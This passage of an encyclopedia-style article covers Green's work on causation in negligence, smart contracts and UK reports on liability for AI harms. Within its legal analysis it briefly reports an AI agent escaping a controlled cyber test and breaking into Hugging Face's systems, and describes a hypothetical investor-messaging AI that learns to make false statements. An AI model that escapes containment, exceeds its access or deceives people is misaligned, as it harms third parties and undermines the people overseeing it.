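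Marta Infantino objects more broadly that the book presents itself as pragmatic but still looks for one formula to fit every case. The Supreme Court Library Queensland, in its summary of Green's *Causation in negligence*, likewise concedes that a sceptic might find the idea "too good to be true", though it goes on to praise the work. Green used "pragmatic" in opposition to philosophical "hand-wringing", which a lawyer can sensibly avoid while still wanting a general test. Infantino's objection has more force against the details. The formula needs a counting rule to handle innocent causes, and applying the word "operative" requires most of the difficult judgments about intervening events and foreseeability that courts used to make separately.

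### What the courts have taken from the book

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and some other territories, quoted the book within a year of publication, in the case of Kamal Williams, who had gone to hospital in Bermuda with acute appendicitis. Because staff did not order an urgent scan, surgeons operated at least two hours and twenty minutes later than they should have. Poison from his ruptured appendix had been building up for about six hours, and it injured his heart and lungs. The trial judge awarded him only $2,000, for the extra pain of waiting, because prompt treatment might not have prevented the complications.

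The Privy Council upheld a larger award of $60,000. It inferred that the delay had "materially contributed" to a single continuous process that caused the injury. That phrase comes from Bonnington Castings, a 1956 case about a foundry worker who had inhaled silica dust, only some of it through his employer's fault.

Lord Toulson quoted two sentences from page 97 of Green's book and called them succinct. In them, Green wrote that a defendant should, where possible, pay only for the part of the damage he caused, but must pay for all of an indivisible injury to which he contributed. She described both propositions as "trite", so Lord Toulson was using her as a reliable guide to existing law. His judgment does not mention the Necessary Breach Analysis.

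The judgment contradicts her on one point. In Bailey v Ministry of Defence, negligent hospital care and pancreatitis that was nobody's fault together left a patient so weak that she inhaled her own vomit and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable and said it was modifying the but-for test. According to S. H. Bailey, Green thinks there should have been no liability. The Privy Council approved the result and thought the case satisfied the but-for test, because the patient's total weakness had caused the harm.

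Lawyers still use the passage from page 97. Valentine, a barrister, calls it "oft-quoted", and Charles (2023), in *Material Contribution and Holmes v Poeton Holdings Limited*, treats it as the classic definition of material contribution. Charles adds that the law may be less well established than Green suggested, since the Court of Appeal in Holmes thought that appeal judges had only recently extended the doctrine to indivisible injuries.

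In Holmes, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith also named Jane Stapleton, Sandy Steel and Green as pre-eminent among scholars who had brought to the subject "levels of analysis that are frequently absent in the authorities", but he decided the case on a different basis. Mr Holmes had developed Parkinson's disease after breathing an industrial solvent at work, and the trial judge had held his employer liable for all the consequences, according to the law reporters ICLR. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because studies of rodents did not prove that the solvent causes Parkinson's in humans. On those findings, Mr Holmes would also have failed Stage 1 of Green's test.

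The court's statement of the law is harder to reconcile with her book. The court held that a claimant with an indivisible disease only has to prove a material contribution, and does not have to satisfy the but-for test, which is the core of Green's analysis. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, criticises the judgment for turning full liability from an exception into the default, even when nobody can say how much the defendant contributed.

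Valentine illustrates the danger with a bridge that collapses under more than ten tonnes. Ten lorries are on it, and only one is there through negligence. The other nine would have brought it down anyway. Read literally, Holmes would make the negligent party pay for the whole bridge, which Valentine thinks the judges cannot have intended. Under Green's Stage 1, the negligent party would pay nothing, because the breach made no difference. The Court of Appeal expressly left cases of "oversubscribed" causes to be decided when they arise.

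## Smart contracts and liability for harm caused by AI

In March 2020, two months into her term as Law Commissioner, Green told Counsel magazine that she hoped the government might ask the Commission to examine technology problems including product liability for malfunctioning software and the use of AI in recruitment and disclosure. Disclosure is the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over relevant documents. On recruitment, she cited Oxford Internet Institute research on programs that rely on historical data. If a company used to favour men, for example, such a program can pick up that preference and entrench it.

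She had also started an "AI and emerging tech incubator" at the Commission, a forum and shared resource where teams could consider how new technology might affect their projects, as a problem or a solution. Green wanted it to become a standard stage of every project because she thought AI mattered to all the Commission's work, not only her own team's. Her colleagues were then working on cybercrime and automated vehicles, and she was watching how quantum computing might affect cryptocurrency mining. It is unclear how long the incubator lasted.

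In the interview she identified questions about AI but did not propose answers. OxTalks lists her as a speaker at "AI in the Law or AI in the Place of Law?", an Oxford colloquium in May 2023. The University of Bristol lists her current research interests as digital assets and technological innovation, particularly smart contracts, Web3, stablecoins and ways of settling disputes out of court, and does not name AI among them. Her thinking about automated systems is clearest in her work on smart contracts, which are computer programs that automatically carry out some or all of an agreement's obligations.

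### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Much of the interview concerned Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal had decided the week before. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where the trading firm B2C2 used a program that set prices and placed orders without human involvement. The programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program found too few orders to calculate a price.

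In April 2017 an error by Quoine cut off the supply of outside prices to its exchange, and most of the orders disappeared. Quoine's software was meanwhile closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. A mistake about a fundamental term can make a contract void if the other party knew of it, but nobody at B2C2 had known about these trades when the computers made them. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer had expected the fallback price to apply only against somebody who was making a mistake, and had meant to take advantage of that. He had not, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have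 asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Green wondered whether a court should consider only what programmers actually knew or also what they ought to have known, and how the law of agency and the available remedies would apply. She sided with neither the majority nor Lord Mance in the published interview.

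The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, because its programmer can work out in advance what it will do. A machine learning system's behaviour emerges from training, and its programmer may never have thought about the price, so the approach suits it less well. Lord Mance's question would be easier to apply to AI because it does not depend on how the program works, but traders would be less certain that a completed deal was final.

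Green had already addressed a related problem, how to interpret a contract written in code, in a 2018 article in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly. She argued that a judge would gain little from an expert's literal translation, because the logic of code differs from that of human language. She suggested asking what a "reasonable coder" would take the program to mean. Suppose an insurance program pays a farmer whenever monthly rainfall is below 50, and the weather service switches from millimetres to inches. A wet month of 80 millimetres now appears as about 3, and the program pays. Translated literally, the code requires the payment, but a reasonable coder who saw that the rest of the program used millimetres would conclude that the parties had meant 50 millimetres. Because the program has already paid the farmer, the insurer needs an order for repayment as well as a ruling on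 what the code meant.

Her team at the Law Commission advised the government on smart contracts in November 2021. The Commission concluded that existing contract law could accommodate them without new legislation, and that judges could develop the law case by case. It took a similar approach to Green's on interpretation, asking what the coded terms would mean to someone who understands code. In June 2026 she published a chapter called "Smart Contracts and the Unexpected".

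### The Commission's paper on AI

The Law Commission published its discussion paper *AI and the Law* on 31 July 2025, ten months after Green had left. The paper credits a central team of Laura Burgoyne (team manager), Michael Workman (lead lawyer, on secondment from a law firm) and Saiba Ahuja (research assistant). It neither credits nor cites Green, and so gives no reason to treat it as her work or her view. The Commission wanted to start a discussion and made no proposals for reform.

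Its central concern is the liability gap, where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is legally liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it and must find a human being or company to sue. The Commission thinks gaps are most likely with systems that act with little human control and change their behaviour as they learn.

It gives the example of a robot that cleans homes by itself. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, tested it an enormous number of times without an injury, and followed every applicable standard. In one customer's home it injures an infant, and nobody can discover why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or it may have determined that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

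A negligence claim would face several difficulties. It is hard to prove that the makers' conduct caused an injury that nobody can explain. The makers would also argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the injury. The Commission points out that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. A machine that shares a house with an infant could obviously injure the child. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and are not liable.

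Conversely, if everyone knows that AI behaves unpredictably, a court might treat any harm it causes as foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

The example illustrates a gap in the law as a whole less well, because the Commission applies only negligence to it. A robot is a physical product, and under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 the producer of a defective product is liable for personal injury without proof of fault. The family might therefore still succeed if it could show that the robot was defective. The gap is wider for downloaded programs, because the Commission doubts that the Act covers software by itself.

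Even when someone was careless, the victim may not know whom to sue. The Commission describes an AI system that helps doctors diagnose patients. One company builds a general-purpose model, another adapts it for medical use, a third prepares the data and a fourth writes the surrounding software. The healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design. The company that prepared the data may have influenced the results considerably, but it is far removed from the patient, and whether it owes her a duty of care is uncertain. She would probably need an expensive expert, who might not be able to see the technical details because they are trade secrets.

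The law has dealt with long supply chains before. In 1932 the House of Lords established in Donoghue v Stevenson that a ginger beer manufacturer could owe a duty to a customer who had bought nothing from it directly. The Commission accepts that courts may adapt in the same way to AI. It also says that a liability gap is not necessarily a fault in the law, because much harm done by people and companies already goes uncompensated.

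Another of its examples is a harder version of the problem in Quoine. A company lets an AI system write to investors without any employee reading the messages, and the system learns that it wins more business when it makes false statements. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime, but the company did not know of any particular statement and may not have realised that there was a risk. In Quoine the judges could at least ask what the programmer had in mind when he chose the price, whereas in this example nobody chose to lie.

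The Commission ends by discussing whether some AI systems should become legal persons, as companies are. A victim could then sue the system itself. But the developer might use the system to avoid liability, and the system would need its own money to pay damages. Courts would also have to decide what standard of care to apply to a system that is better than a human professional at some tasks and worse at others. The Commission called legal personality a "potentially radical" option and did not propose it. It was unsure whether any existing system was advanced enough to justify the change.

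### The UKJT's legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was more confident. It published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, after a public consultation in January and February. A team of six, including Lavy and Munden, drafted it in consultation with a wider group of eight experts. Green was in the wider group, so the statement's conclusions are not hers individually. Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's paper, was in the same group, so the two documents did not come from entirely separate groups of people.

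Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* says that the statement is not binding, but that English judges have adopted earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement covers unintended harm and defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", a definition that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls deceptively simple. The taskforce associates autonomy with unpredictable results, opaque reasoning and limited user control.

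The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. Where there is no contract, the main claim is in negligence, and the taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI. A radiologist who uses AI to read scans owes the patient the same duty as one who reads them unaided. The developer of the scanning tool may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of the general-purpose model on which the tool is built is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee.

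A&O Shearman notes that this leaves companies that build applications in a "squeezed middle". Their customers may hold them liable, while the developer of the underlying model may refuse to share the cost. The firm also finds it odd that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to fix risks, but thinks the danger of being sued for leaving a fault uncorrected will usually outweigh any temptation not to issue them.

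An employer is often liable for what its employees do wrong, but the taskforce says nobody can be liable in this way for an AI system, because the system is not a person. The final version adds, however, that some duties, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe, remain with the person who owes them, whoever does the work. A hospital could therefore have to compensate a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the hospital had taken all reasonable care. It could then seek a contribution from the developer.

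The taskforce thinks that the but-for test for causation will often work. A court can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and experts can run simulations to see whether a different input or safeguard would have changed the result. If proof is systematically impossible, courts might turn to the approach in Fairchild, the asbestos case in which increasing the risk was enough, though they have not yet applied it outside personal injury. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement also discusses "material contribution to damage" for cases in which no single party's carelessness was necessary or sufficient to cause the injury. This is the doctrine in the passage that the Privy Council quoted from Green's book.

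The statement is less definite about highly autonomous systems. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks that the more an AI system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the resulting harm. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce also acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. These views are compatible, since the developer may be the obvious person to sue and still have a good defence. But the claim that existing law can cope then depends partly on changes that judges have yet to make.

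That same month, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a controlled cyber security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies the questions the taskforce examined to the incident. A claimant could easily identify a defendant, because OpenAI had built the agent and run the test. Under English law, the dispute would be over whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care and whether it had been careless in containing the agent.

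### How far the Commission and the taskforce disagree

Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, discussed two possible liability gaps with the Law Gazette. One arises when AI causes harm even though it was used reasonably and nobody was negligent. The other concerns proof of causation, which he thought was more of a problem in theory than in practice because courts had found ways to deal with mesothelioma claims. He also stressed that the statement describes only what the law is, not what it should be.

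The taskforce and the Commission therefore disagree less than their difference in tone suggests. Both accept that negligence law leaves some victims of AI without compensation. The taskforce shows that judges can decide most claims, but it does not show that the results would be fair or that an ordinary person could afford to sue. Its comparison with mesothelioma is also somewhat optimistic, because the courts have been cautious about extending Fairchild.

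The MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights were more critical. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, they called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". They objected that powerful developers are far too free to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to identify risks. This objection is relevant to the taskforce's expectation that contracts will settle most disputes, because the stronger party tends to write the contract. The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator.

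According to Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had earlier found "significant legal gaps" in how UK law deals with advanced AI assistants. In one of its four scenarios, an assistant gradually makes a user's political opinions more intolerant. Negligence law would probably not compensate him even if he could prove every step, because it does not normally treat a change of opinion as damage. The taskforce's confidence is much better founded for physical harm, such as a missed tumour or a broken leg.

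### Applying Green's causation test to AI

This paragraph applies the Necessary Breach Analysis from Green's book to AI, which she does not do there herself. Her test may help when several companies were careless. Suppose one firm leaves scans of a rare tumour out of the data for a diagnostic tool, and another sets the tool to ignore faint signs. Either mistake alone would have made the tool miss a patient's tumour, so under the but-for test each firm can say that the tool would have missed it anyway. Green would first remove both mistakes together, and the claim passes this first stage if the tool would then probably have found the tumour in time to prevent the harm.

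The patient must still show that each firm's mistake was having an effect when the tool misread the scan, which the opacity of AI makes difficult. An expert could correct one mistake at a time and run the scan again, but only with access to the model and the records. The tool might also have missed the tumour for a reason that was nobody's fault. If only one firm had been careless, Green's rule of counting sources would then find one careless source and one innocent one, and the patient would lose however likely it was that the firm's mistake had mattered more.

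If everyone took reasonable care, the test does not help the family in the Commission's robot example, because there is no breach to remove. Only some form of strict liability would fill that gap.

The Law Commission is now considering how far strict liability should extend. Its consultation on product liability, the subject Green had raised in 2020, opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products, even when a customer downloads them. Under the proposals, a court could presume that a product was defective in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, unless the defendant proved otherwise. That would help the patient with the diagnostic tool more than a new test of causation in negligence would, because she would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

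The proposals also cover psychiatric harm and the destruction or corruption of data. According to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, the government promised in its October budget that a further consultation in 2027 will build on the Commission's review and consider who should be liable for cyber breaches.
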